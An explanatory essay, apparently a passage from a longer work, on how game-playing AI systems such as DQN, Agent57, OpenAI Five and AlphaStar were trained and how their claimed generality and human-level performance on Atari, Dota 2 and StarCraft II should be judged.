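The attacks on KataGo are an unusually severe test, because the attacker could practise against a fixed opponent as often as it liked and consult that opponent's network. No human champion has ever had to allow this. The properties that made Go tractable also helped the attacker, which had the same perfect simulator and could run trials just as easily. In ordinary play KataGo remains far stronger than any person. But Go also favours the defender, since the rules are fixed and the program is very strong on average, and three reasonable defences still failed. A human professional who lost a large group to this attack could probably recognise the danger in the next game, while KataGo needed retraining and was then vulnerable to a variation.

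## Atari agents: one learning method, a separate network for each game

Brundage wrote that AlphaGo would have impressed him more if DeepMind had simply applied its Atari program, DQN (deep Q-network), to Go. DQN learned from the screen image and the score to play games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s and 1980s. Its designers gave it no game-specific strategies and used the same design and settings for every game.

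Researchers run the Atari games through the Arcade Learning Environment, software that imitates the console on an ordinary computer. It sends a learning program the screen image and accepts one of up to 18 joystick actions. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) repeats three reasons the environment's creators gave for using it to assess general competence: the games vary widely, each is interesting enough to represent problems that come up in practice, and independent companies made them, so researchers could not design them to suit their own methods.

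### How DQN learned from the screen

DQN's network takes the four most recent frames, reduced to grey images of 84 by 84 pixels, and outputs one number for each joystick action. This number, Q(s, a), estimates the reward the program will collect if it takes action a in situation s and plays as well as it can afterwards. Later rewards count for less, because each is multiplied by a discount factor γ of 0.99 for every decision the program has to wait. The program usually chooses the action with the highest estimate, but during most of training it acts at random 10% of the time to try alternatives.

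After each action the program has slightly better information than before, and it uses this to compute a target for its estimate:

y = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Training adjusts the network to reduce (y − Q(s, a))². Suppose the estimate for moving left is 5, the move earns a reward of 1, and the best estimate in the new situation is 6. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 6 = 6.94, so training raises the estimate towards 6.94. Over many games, the estimates for early actions come to reflect rewards that arrive much later.

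Neural networks had often become unstable when researchers trained them this way, partly because successive frames are so alike. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) stored the program's last million experiences and trained on random samples from them. DQN beat all earlier learning methods on six of the seven games they tested, and a human expert on three. For a larger test in 2015, DeepMind also computed the targets with an older copy of the network, so that the targets did not shift with every adjustment. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reported that this version beat previous methods on 43 of 49 games and exceeded 75% of a professional games tester's level on more than half. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, it learned to dig a tunnel at one end so that the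 ball would destroy the wall from behind.

### What was general about DQN

Kumaran and Hassabis of DeepMind described DQN as the first "general purpose learning agent" of its kind. They hoped that such technology would one day let people ask Google's app to plan a backpacking trip through Europe. Their enthusiasm was understandable, since most earlier successes at learning from images or sound had depended on features that engineers designed by hand. DQN learned to choose joystick actions from pixels without such features, which Plaat calls a major achievement.

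"General" describes the learning method better than it describes any of the trained players. DeepMind trained a new network from scratch for each of the 49 games. The Breakout network could not play Pong, although both games involve moving a paddle to meet a ball, and training it did not shorten the Pong network's training. AlphaZero later had the same limitation, with a separate network for each of its three board games.

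Training one network on several games in succession is hard because learning a new game tends to overwrite what the network learned from earlier ones. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2017) reduced this problem by slowing changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier games. Their network learned several of ten Atari games but did not match ten separate DQNs.

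The method had little built-in knowledge. Its designers assumed that the input was visual and supplied the score, the number of available actions and a signal when the player lost a life, but not what each action did. They chose the learning settings in informal trials on five games and then kept them fixed, so the results on the other 44 are good evidence that the method did not need adjusting for each game.

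The network's design nevertheless included some useful assumptions. In *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015) built several of them into a much simpler linear program, which added up weighted features of the screen and achieved scores competitive with DQN's. This suggests that much of DQN's success came from assumptions that suit Atari screens and might not suit other tasks. It does not make DQN less general within Atari, since the same features served every game.

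### The human-normalised score

A thousand points may be a triumph in one Atari game and a poor result in another. To compare games, DeepMind used a human-normalised score, which puts random play at 0% and its human tester at 100%:

100 × (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

*Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (2021) reproduces the figures for Breakout. Random play earned 1.7 points, the tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2, so DQN's normalised score was

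100 × (401.2 − 1.7) / (31.8 − 1.7) = 1,327%.

Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player explores underground rooms full of traps, was a complete failure. DQN scored 0. A later set of reference scores in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) gives 0 for random play and 4,753.3 for a person, which makes the calculation

100 × (0 − 0) / (4,753.3 − 0) = 0%.

DQN's immediate successors did no better on it. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) lists DQN and four improved versions at 0.0%.

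The human reference was a professional tester who practised each game for about two hours and then played about 20 rounds of up to five minutes, without sound. This standard is sensible for competent play but, as Badia and colleagues acknowledge, well below what people can achieve. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019), Toromanoff and colleagues replaced the tester's scores with human world records. The Breakout record is 864 points, so DQN's score of 401.2 falls from 1,327% against the tester to about 46% against the record. The Montezuma's Revenge record is 1,219,200, and a program can pass the usual human reference with less than 0.4% of that score.

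World records are a high standard because the specialists who set them may have played for years, and a record game can last for hours. They are the better comparison for claims of superhuman play, but the tester's score is more useful for judging how many games a method can learn to a reasonable level.

### How averages hide failures

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) reports that DQN's mean normalised score across the 49 games was 241.1% and its median was 93.5%, where 100% represents human performance. A few very high scores account for much of the difference, so the mean doesn't show that DQN was generally more than twice as good as a person. Breakout alone, where DQN scored 1,327%, added about 27 percentage points to the mean.

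The median is less sensitive to extreme scores, but it can hide failures too. With 49 games, it is the 25th-highest score, so it would not change if the 24 lowest all fell to zero. For example, *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports that DQN scored only 7% on Asteroids. Double DQN, a successor that corrected DQN's tendency to overestimate future rewards, raised the mean to 330.3% and the median to 114.7% but still scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge.

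### Measuring generality by which games a system fails

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, proposed a measure that considers which problems a system fails, since they accept that every system will fail at something. If a system solves nearly all the easy problems and fails only the hard ones, they regard it as general but limited in ability. If it fails some easy problems while solving harder ones, they suspect specialisation. They write that a pocket calculator that cannot handle very long numbers is still general at multiplication, but one that could multiply only even numbers would not be.

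The measure needs a difficulty for each game, which they estimated with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. It models the probability that a system succeeds at a game as

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the system's ability, b is the game's difficulty, and a is how sharply the game separates strong systems from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the system has an even chance. A fitting procedure finds the values that best match a large table of results. The researchers then group games of similar difficulty and calculate

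generality = 1 / Σ σ_h²,

where σ_h² is the variance of the system's scores on games at difficulty level h, and the sum runs over all levels.

In this invented example, 1 is a success and 0 a failure:

| Game | Difficulty | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Easy | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Medium | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Medium | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Hard | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | Hard | 0 | 0 |

Both agents succeed at four of six games. Agent A's results never vary within a level, so its variances add up to 0 and its generality is infinite. Agent B has a variance of 0.25 on the easy games, 0 on the medium ones and 0.25 on the hard ones, so its generality is 1 / 0.5 = 2.

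The generality score is meaningful only alongside a measure of ability. An agent that failed all six games would also have infinite generality. An agent that won both hard games and lost all the others would too, because the formula measures consistency within each difficulty level, not whether results get worse as difficulty rises.

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo applied the measure to about 40 techniques on the 49 Atari games, counting a result as a success if it reached the human reference. More able techniques tended to have more uneven scores, with a correlation of −0.68 between ability and evenness. But ability was almost uncorrelated with generality (−0.16), so they concluded that progress on Atari had not significantly reduced generality.

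That conclusion has limits. The researchers had to leave out seven games that every technique failed, including Montezuma's Revenge, and one that every technique passed. Many of the techniques were also closely related to DQN. If related techniques share a weakness, the model will assign high difficulty to the games that expose it, and failing them will not count as specialisation. And since most of the techniques trained a new network for each game, the measure describes how general the learning methods were.

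### What made the Atari games easier

Atari lacks some of the conveniences of Go. The program does not know the rules in advance, and one screen may not show everything that matters. But the benchmark has other simplifications:

- **Exact repetition.** In the original emulator, the same actions from the same start always produced the same game.
- **Frequent rewards.** Most of the games award points often, so a program soon finds out whether it is doing well.
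- **Plentiful practice.** In 2015 DQN had the equivalent of about 38 days of continuous play on each game, some 460 times as long as the human tester's two hours.
- **Familiar games.** The collection is small and public. Togelius (2016), in *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!*, points out that researchers can therefore adjust a whole system to the games on which they will test it.

DQN's designers further simplified the task by converting every gain in points to +1 and every loss to −1 during training. This let them use the same settings for games with very different scoring, but it made large and small rewards count the same.

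### Agent57 and the games with rare rewards

Good methods failed most badly on the Atari games that lack frequent rewards. By 2020 MuZero had passed the human reference on 51 of the 57 games then in standard use, and R2D2, another DeepMind program, had passed it on 52. Badia and colleagues note that such programs often failed to learn at all on the remaining games.

They identify two difficulties. In Montezuma's Revenge a player may need hundreds of actions to reach the first reward, so a program that acts partly at random will almost never find it. In Skiing the reward comes only at the end of the run and includes a five-second penalty for each missed gate, so the program has to learn which of its many earlier movements added time.

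One way round the first difficulty is to let a person do some of the exploring. In *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, Hosu and Rebedea (2016) started training from positions that people had reached in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, and got substantially better results than earlier learning methods. The method needs human play and an emulator that can restore a saved position, which few real tasks offer.

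DeepMind's Agent57 explored without human demonstrations. It built on an earlier program that gave itself an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, so that it had something to learn from before it scored any points. The total reward was

r = r_game + β × r_novelty,

where β sets how much the program values novelty. Agent57 used separate networks to estimate the two kinds of future reward, which made learning more stable.

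It also learned 32 ways of playing at once, each with its own β and discount factor, up to 0.9999. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 1,000 decisions away keeps about 0.004% of its value, while at 0.9999 it keeps about 90%. Giving distant rewards more weight helps in games like Skiing. Before each round, a controller chose one of the 32 based on their recent scores, so the balance between exploring and scoring could differ from game to game and change during training.

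Agent57 was the first deep-learning program to beat the human reference on all 57 games, using one set of settings. A high mean score can include games below that level, but Agent57 had none. Each game still had its own training run, so the advance was again in the generality of the method.

Agent57 also needed a great deal of practice. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) gives its scores after 90 billion frames, which is over 47 years of play at the console's normal speed. On Alien, it had 3,094 points after one billion frames, less than half the human reference of about 7,128, and it eventually reached 252,890. A later program, MEME, had 41,049 points on Alien after 200 million frames, which is still more than five weeks of play. By Chollet's standard of skill-acquisition efficiency, that improvement is as relevant to generality as the earlier rise in final scores.

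### Changing the starting point and the controls

If a game repeats exactly, a program can succeed without reacting to the screen. Mnih and colleagues mention an earlier system that evolved strategies by replaying identical sequences and learned to exploit flaws in several games. To prevent this, DQN's evaluations varied each game slightly, with up to 30 idle actions at the start and a random action 5% of the time.

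*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* describes a harder test that started each round from one of 100 positions taken from a human expert's play. DQN's mean score fell from 241.1% to 122.0% and its median from 93.5% to 47.5%. Double DQN's median fell less, from 114.7% to 88.4%. The comparison is imperfect because rounds from human positions could last 30 minutes instead of five and counted only points earned after the starting position. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* shows DQN dropping from 43% to 7% on Alien but rising from 246% to 685% on Assault. On Breakout it kept most of its lead, with 1,149%. DQN had therefore learned more than a fixed sequence of moves in at least some games, but its average score depended heavily on the test conditions.

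In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2018), Machado and colleagues made the emulator unpredictable by giving it a 25% chance at each step of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the program's new one. They compared DQN with a method called the Brute, which memorises successful sequences of actions without using the screen. The Brute could do well when the same actions always produced the same result, but it did poorly with the random repeats, while DQN could still learn. They recommended making the random repeats a standard part of Atari tests.

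### Changing the games

A person who can play Breakout can still play it if the paddle is moved slightly higher. In *Schema Networks* (2017), Kansky and colleagues tested A3C, a later DeepMind learning method, on changes like this. They trained it on their own version of ordinary Breakout and then, without further training, raised the paddle or put a wall in front of the bricks. A3C's scores dropped sharply. Their own program did much better, but it was given a list of the objects on the screen, while A3C had to find them in the image. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that A3C is weak than that their method is better.

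Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, tested DQN on variations built into the Atari games. Many of the games have several modes and difficulty levels, which players selected with switches on the console. These settings change the traffic in Freeway, for instance, or make the enemies in Space Invaders invisible. DQN networks trained on one setting often did badly on others that looked very similar. Standard techniques for discouraging a network from fitting its training examples too closely improved the results, and gave a better starting point for further training on the new setting. Some of the weakness therefore came from how researchers had trained DQN, since they had little reason to guard against overfitting while everyone tested networks on the same game used to train them.

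These tests make small changes to a familiar game. Togelius helped create the General Video Game AI competition to test learning programs on games their designers had never seen. Each entry plays ten two-dimensional games, and the organisers add new games for each round because entrants can study the old ones. The competition removes one of Atari's simplifications but adds two others. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo explain that the programs receive a ready-made description of the game's state instead of pixels, and that they can use a simulator to look ahead. Different programs did best on different games.

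### Atari with a camera and a joystick

The usual benchmark also pauses the game while the program chooses its action. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026), from Keen Technologies, removed this pause. The researchers pointed a camera at a small screen and built a robot that moves a real Atari joystick. The game runs at 60 frames a second whether or not the program has chosen an action. Showing a frame, capturing it and moving the joystick takes about 165 milliseconds, roughly a human reaction time, not counting the network's computation.

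The team trained a program related to DQN on six games, including Pong and Ms. Pac-Man, for five and a half hours at a time, far less than the 38 days of practice DQN had in 2015. The program improved on all six games, with consistent results over at least four runs of each. The researchers measured average reward over time, not human-normalised scores, so the results show that the program can learn under these conditions but not how it compares with a person.

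The program still had some help from printed-style markers on the screen, which it used to locate the picture and detect when it had gained or lost points, so it did not have to read the score. The researchers had chosen Atari because they already understood how learning programs behave on it, and they trained separately on each game.

In their most informative experiment, the team trained each program for six hours, then tested it on its own robot and joystick and on a second set built to the same design. Performance was worse on the second set in all six games. In Pong, the program moved the paddle towards the ball but kept narrowly missing it because the timing was slightly different. In a further test on two games, performance improved when the team let the program continue learning on the new robot. In an emulator, a program can rely on timing that never changes. This experiment indicates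 that a program controlling a robot may need to keep learning when the hardware changes even slightly.

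## OpenAI Five and AlphaStar: restricted rules and machine interfaces

The strategy games Dota 2 and StarCraft II run in real time, unlike the standard Atari benchmark, where the game waits while a program chooses its action. By April 2019, OpenAI's program OpenAI Five had beaten professional players at Dota 2, and DeepMind's AlphaStar had beaten professionals at StarCraft II. Observers then disputed whether the programs and the people had played the same game. OpenAI had left out parts of Dota 2, and both programs exchanged data directly with the game software instead of watching a screen and moving a mouse.

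### Why researchers chose Dota 2 and StarCraft II

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other base. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and collects gold and experience to make it stronger. StarCraft II usually has two players, who gather resources, build bases and command up to hundreds of units. Each player chooses one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which work so differently that each needs its own strategies.

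OpenAI (2018) chose a complex video game because such games "start to capture the messiness and continuous nature of the real world". Its researchers hoped that a system that mastered one would be highly general and useful outside games. The table compares Dota 2 and StarCraft II with Go, using figures from *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) and *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019).

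| | Go | Dota 2 | StarCraft II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | None | The map, except near a team's own units and buildings | Enemy units that the player's own units cannot see |
| Length of a game | About 150 moves | About 20,000 decisions in 45 minutes | Thousands of actions in about 10 minutes |
| Choices at each decision | About 250 | 8,000 to 80,000, depending on the hero | About 10²⁶ |
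| Pace | Players take turns | Real time | Real time |

The number of possible actions depends partly on how designers describe the controls. An order in StarCraft II combines a type of action with any subset of the player's units and a target, so the number of possible orders grows quickly. In June 2018, OpenAI counted only about 1,000 valid actions at a typical moment in Dota 2, because it left out continuous choices such as exactly where to aim.

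Dota 2 and StarCraft II therefore lack several of the conveniences that Karpathy found in Go, but they have the two he called critical. A program can play as many games as its owners' computers can run, and every game ends with a clear result. According to OpenAI, its program had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota 2 by April 2019.

### How OpenAI Five learned

Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second, and OpenAI Five acts on every fourth frame. The game software sends it about 16,000 numbers each time, such as the position and health of every visible unit. Five copies of one neural network, one per hero, turn these numbers into a probability for each available action. The program then draws an action according to these probabilities, without the look-ahead search that AlphaGo uses. The network keeps a memory between steps, so it can account for enemies that have moved out of sight.

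The network started from random weights and learned by self-play. It played 80% of its games against its current self and 20% against older versions, to keep it able to beat strategies it had stopped using. Training made an action more likely if it led to more reward than the network predicted, and less likely if it led to less. The algorithm, proximal policy optimization, limits how much a single update can change the network's behaviour.

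A win or loss after 20,000 decisions gives little indication of which decisions were good. The team therefore added smaller rewards for things that experienced players consider useful. Winning earned 5, for example, destroying an outer tower earned 2.25, and a hero's death cost 1. They also had to decide how far a hero should share in its team-mates' rewards. If ρᵢ is hero i's own reward and ρ̄ is the team's average, the hero received

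rᵢ = (1 − τ) × ρᵢ + τ × ρ̄,

where τ is a setting they called team spirit. Suppose one hero earns 1 and the other four earn nothing, so that the average is 0.2. At τ = 0.3, the successful hero receives 0.7 + 0.06 = 0.76 and each of the others receives 0.06. At τ = 1, all five receive 0.2. A low value helped the heroes learn to fight individually early in training, and the team later raised it to 1.

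In a small experiment, Berner and colleagues also trained a network on wins and losses alone. It reached a rating of 155 on a scale where a simple scripted program scores about 100 and the version that beat the world champions scores 254. The added rewards made learning much faster, but the network could learn to play without them. It was still well below professional level when the experiment ended.

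OpenAI's researchers had expected such long games to need new kinds of algorithm, such as ones that plan using higher-level actions, as Russell says people do. Instead, an existing algorithm worked once they ran it on enough computers. This is good evidence that researchers had underestimated simple methods, but it does not refute Russell. His example of a five-year plan involves a trillion elementary actions, 50 million times as many as a game of Dota 2.

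### Which restrictions OpenAI lifted

OpenAI's engineers started with a simplified version of Dota 2 and added features over ten months. The table compares the rules and the interface at three dates.

| Feature | June 2018 | 5 August 2018 | 13 April 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heroes | The same fixed five for both teams | Choice from 18 | Choice from 17 of the game's 117 |
| Wards, which reveal part of the map | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
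| Roshan, a powerful neutral monster | Left out | Included | Included |
| Items that make a hero invisible | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Summons and illusions | Banned | Banned | Items that give a player several units to control still banned |
| Couriers, which carry purchases to heroes | Five, invulnerable | Five, invulnerable | One per team, as in the normal game |
| Two items, Bottle and Divine Rapier | Banned | Banned | Allowed |
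| Choice of items to buy and abilities to improve | Scripted | Scripted | Scripted |
| Average reaction time | 80 milliseconds | 200 milliseconds | 217 milliseconds |
| View of the game | Structured data | Structured data | Structured data |

Wards and Roshan were important additions, since OpenAI called them central to professional play. The company recalled in its rules for the August match that many commenters had expected this work to take another year.

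The scripts, by contrast, remained to the end. A human player decides which items to buy in response to the game, whereas OpenAI Five followed a fixed list for each hero. Berner and colleagues believe it would have played better without the scripts, but they saw no reason to remove them once it was winning. The scripts also meant that OpenAI Five did not have to learn part of the strategy.

The change log shows that on 18 August 2018 the team removed some inputs that they labelled "cheating" observations. OpenAI had announced in June that its program had access to the same information as people, so that claim may not have been quite accurate at the time.

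The results at each stage were as follows.

| Date | Opponents | Result for OpenAI Five | Choice of heroes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June 2018 | OpenAI staff and audience members | 4 wins | Same five for both teams |
| 5 August 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | 2 wins, 1 loss | Draft in the wins, audience choice in the loss |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1 win, 2 losses | Draft |
| 22–23 August 2018 | Pain Gaming and a team of Chinese veterans | 2 losses | Pre-set line-ups |
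| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3 wins | Pre-set line-ups and a draft |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 4 wins | Pre-set line-up, draft and identical teams |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 3 wins | Draft |
| 13 April 2019 | OG, the reigning world champions | 2 wins | Draft |

The losses of 22 and 23 August came at The International, the game's world championship, a few days after OpenAI switched to a single courier. They don't show how much the courier rule mattered, because the opponents were also stronger than in early August. OpenAI attributes the later improvement mainly to training with eight times as much compute. The version that beat OG won 99.9% of its games against the version that played at The International.

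### Keeping a trained network when the rules change

Training OpenAI Five from scratch after each change would have been too slow, so the team developed a procedure they called surgery. Suppose a layer of the network computes y = Wx from its inputs x, and a new rule requires further inputs x′. The team gave these inputs weights of zero:

y = Wx + 0 × x′

The modified network at first behaved exactly like the old one, and training could then move the new weights away from zero if the inputs were useful. The team introduced new actions in a growing share of practice games. They began doing this after suddenly giving the network control of buyback (paying gold to revive a dead hero immediately). The network used it poorly, and its overall skill dropped.

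Over twenty such operations succeeded, and the team moved to a new version of the game only eight days before the match with OG. OpenAI Five could therefore keep most of its skill through moderate rule changes if it could practise under the new rules. This is a limited but useful kind of transfer. Most of the Atari networks that failed after small changes to their games had no chance to practise on the changed versions.

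A second network, called Rerun, started from random weights under the final rules. In two months, it learned to beat the champion version in over 98% of games, with about a fifth of the computing used to train that version. Training under the simpler rules of 2018 had therefore not been necessary to reach that level of play. Rerun's play got worse when it began to use Divine Rapier, an item that drops when its owner dies and that enemies can then take. Its play improved again when the team banned the item.

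### What the limited hero pool shows about difficulty

The most important restriction still in force against OG was the pool of 17 heroes. There are 6,188 ways to choose five heroes for one team, and 792 ways to choose five of the remaining twelve for the other, which makes

6,188 × 792 = 4,900,896

possible pairings of teams. With all 117 heroes, the same calculation gives

167,549,733 × 134,153,712 ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁶,

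or about 4.6 billion times as many. (Irpan has 9,801,792 pairings for 17 heroes because he multiplies by a further two, but the calculation already distinguishes the two sides.)

The small pool greatly simplified the draft, in which teams take turns choosing heroes before the game. OpenAI Five's network could estimate each team's chance of winning from the first few frames, so the researchers calculated these estimates in advance for all 4.9 million possible pairs of lineups. They then used minimax, the procedure behind Deep Blue, to find the pick with the best worst-case result. If those estimates took an hour, the estimates for 117 heroes would take over 500,000 years. As Irpan points out, a program for the full game would have to learn how to draft.

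The size of the hero pool also determines what share of the possible team pairings a program can play in training. At 45 minutes a game, 45,000 years of self-play is about 500 million games, or roughly 100 for every pairing of teams from 17 heroes. With 117 heroes, the same amount of play would cover at most one pairing in 40 million. These figures are rough because the pool and the length of games varied during training, but they suggest that OpenAI Five had probably practised most of the pairings it could meet, while almost every pairing in the full game would be new to it.

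The ratio of 4.6 billion does not measure how much harder the full game is to learn, because heroes move, fight and earn gold in similar ways, and what a program learns about one pairing helps with many others. Human professionals play with the full pool even though no one could play more than a tiny fraction of the pairings in a lifetime.

Experiments give a better idea of how much adding heroes slows training, but their results conflict. Berner and colleagues found that early training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than with 17. The test games used only five heroes, so the experiment measured how much the extra heroes held back play with those five, not how well the program played the other 75. It also covered only early training, when the program played far below professional level.

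OpenAI's attempt to enlarge the pool for actual matches was less successful. The company reported that after The International it spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes. Play with the new heroes reached roughly the 95th percentile of human players but was improving too slowly to reach professional level by April. OpenAI suggested that the network might be too small, that the new heroes needed better-matched opponents, or that they needed more time to catch up with the old ones. The final pool shrank from 18 to 17 because a game update had significantly changed the abilities of one hero, Lich. Adding heroes probably requires far less extra training than the number of pairings implies, but more than the early experiment indicated.

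### The critics' case and OpenAI's replies

Irpan was impressed by the win over OG but disappointed that the game was limited to 17 heroes. Go players had learned new openings from AlphaGo, and he had hoped Dota 2 players would similarly learn from OpenAI Five. A strategy that works against those 17 heroes may fail against one of the other 100, so people could not tell which of the program's unusual behaviors were worth copying. For the same reason, the win does not show that its strategies would have worked in the full game.

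The restrictions also favoured the side that had trained under them. OG's players had spent years learning which heroes work well together in the full game, while OpenAI Five had practised the restricted version for the equivalent of thousands of years. The draft for the first game fits this explanation, as OpenAI Five's estimate of its chances of winning rose from 52.8% to 65.1% after OG's first pick. But the estimate is based on how the program plays each hero, and people don't always play them the same way, so it isn't a reliable measure of how bad the pick was.

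OpenAI responded to complaints about the rules by saying that most restrictions covered features it had not yet integrated. In June 2018 it accepted that the fixed heroes made the game very different from elite play, but thought the difference from ordinary public games was smaller. This response reasonably explains OpenAI's engineering priorities, but it doesn't support a claim about the world champions, who play at the elite level.

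Complaints about speed and precision were harder to judge. In June 2018, OpenAI Five averaged 150 to 170 actions a minute, which is not superhuman, but it timed them perfectly and reacted in 80 milliseconds. OpenAI slowed the reactions to 200 milliseconds, saw no change in how the program played, and concluded that the program's strength came from teamwork. Berner and colleagues give 250 milliseconds as a typical human reaction time in laboratory tests and think people are slower during a real game, so the program kept an advantage. Irpan thought that by April 2019 it no longer looked like a machine but like a player with very good mechanics.

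The program also received every visible fact at once, while a person has to move the view and click on units to see them. Berner and colleagues did not think this seriously biased the comparison, but they did not measure its effect. They used structured data instead of screen images because they wanted to study strategy and because drawing every frame would have multiplied the computing they needed. Using structured data sometimes hurt the program too. For a time the data left out shrapnel zones, areas of falling projectiles that people see on the screen, so the program could not avoid entering them, though it learned to leave when its health fell.

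### Letting the public look for weaknesses

Johan Sundstein, who plays for OG as N0tail, said after the match that his team would win at least one game in five against OpenAI Five. He expected to win very reliably if they played 50 games. His claim was about adaptation: people can try something new after a few defeats, while the network's weights stay fixed during a match.

OpenAI's first one-against-one program, in March 2017, beat other programs but played poorly against people. Later, a test player began to beat an improved version consistently. Both times, the team varied the starting conditions of practice games more widely, for example by changing the heroes' speed and health, and the program then did better against people.

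From 18 to 21 April 2019, OpenAI let anyone play against OpenAI Five online. The program won 7,215 of 7,257 games (99.4%) against 3,193 teams. The wins include 3,140 games that the human players abandoned, some straight after an unfavourable draft. Without those games, it won 4,075 of 4,117 (99.0%).

Twenty-nine teams won the remaining 42 games. Irpan had predicted that somebody would find an odd strategy that the program couldn't handle. The win rate alone can't show whether anyone did, because a reliable trick known to a few teams would hardly change an average over thousands of games. The event was a broad test of robustness, but a much weaker search for flaws than the trained attacks on KataGo. It also didn't test the program with the missing heroes.

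### How AlphaStar learned from people and from a league

AlphaStar depended on human play much more than OpenAI Five did. Vinyals and colleagues first trained networks to imitate players in the top 22%, using 971,000 recorded games. Imitation alone produced a program that ranked above 84% of human players.

AlphaStar then improved through self-play, guided by human strategies. The team penalised it when its choices departed from those of the imitation network, and in some games rewarded it for following a build order taken from a human game. To explain why this guidance was needed, they give the example of a program that has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds a few aircraft and uses them badly, it will play worse. Making aircraft worth building would take a precise series of steps over thousands of decisions, which random exploration will almost never produce.

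Simplified AlphaStar experiments confirmed how much the human data mattered. A program trained without any reached a rating of 149 on the team's internal scale, while one with all the forms of human guidance reached 1,540. In Go, however, AlphaGo Zero learned without human games and quickly outplayed a network trained on them. OpenAI Five also learned without imitation, but its designers had built in knowledge through the additional rewards and the scripted purchases.

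Ordinary self-play had another weakness in StarCraft II, where strategy A may beat B, and B beat C, while C beats A. A program can go round such a cycle without getting better. DeepMind therefore trained a league of programs and saved copies of them as permanent opponents. If x is the program's chance of beating a given opponent, one of the rules for choosing opponents gave that opponent a weight of

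(1 − x)ᵖ,

where p sets how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. With p = 1 and three opponents that the program beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, the weights are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. It would then play about 7%, 36% and 57% of these games against them.

The league also contained exploiters, programs that existed only to find weaknesses in the main ones. In the simplified experiments, adding exploiters raised the main program's rating from 1,540 to 1,824. After 44 days the league had almost 900 saved players. The main programs were three separate networks, one for each race.

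### AlphaStar's two sets of matches

In December 2018 an early version of AlphaStar won all ten of its games against two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. DeepMind announced the result in January 2019. The conditions favoured the program in several ways, and DeepMind changed them for a larger test on Battle.net, StarCraft II's official online service.

| | Matches announced in January 2019 | Online games for the *Nature* paper |
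|---|---|---|
| Races | One | All three |
| Maps | One | Four |
| View | No limited camera | A camera that the program must move |
| Limit on actions | Looser | 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds |
| Opponents | Two professionals, five games each | Online players who had agreed to take part |
| Result | 10 wins out of 10 | 61 wins out of 90, above 99.8% of ranked players |

TLO's five losses to AlphaStar in the first matches are less informative because he was not playing his usual race. An early version of AlphaStar with an in-game camera lost a further game to MaNa. That one loss is little evidence about the camera's effect, but the later version's rating is better evidence of its strength.

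Under the stricter conditions, AlphaStar's final networks were rated 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg, all within Grandmaster, the highest league. All three ratings were below that of TLO, a professional whom an earlier version had beaten 5–0 and who was rated 6,336 at about that time.

DeepMind (2019) announced that AlphaStar had played with the same maps and conditions as people. This is nearly right, but AlphaStar used only four of the seven maps then available, because the other three were new and DeepMind had not trained it on them. People may also exclude up to three maps, so the choice was within the rules, but it meant that AlphaStar did not have to play on unfamiliar maps.

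AlphaStar also played under anonymous accounts, which prevented opponents from preparing for it. DeepMind stopped an earlier round of tests after players identified it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the games therefore do not measure how well AlphaStar would withstand people who played it repeatedly, as N0tail wanted to do with OpenAI Five.

### Whether AlphaStar's speed and view were fair

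Vinyals and colleagues write that there is "no universally accepted notion of fairness" in real-time matches between people and computers. They set AlphaStar's limits together with professional players and staff of Blizzard, the game's publisher. Readers can compare the results using the game's own count of effective actions per minute.

| Race | AlphaStar, average | People, average | AlphaStar, maximum | People, maximum |
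|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 183 | 174 | 571 | 873 |
| Protoss | 187 | 165 | 587 | 1,814 |
| Zerg | 211 | 205 | 823 | 4,166 |

AlphaStar acted slightly more often than people on average, but its fastest bursts were much slower than theirs. These counts don't measure how useful each action was. Unlike a person moving a mouse, a program can give a different, precisely aimed order at every step, so limiting the number of actions doesn't remove its advantage in accuracy.

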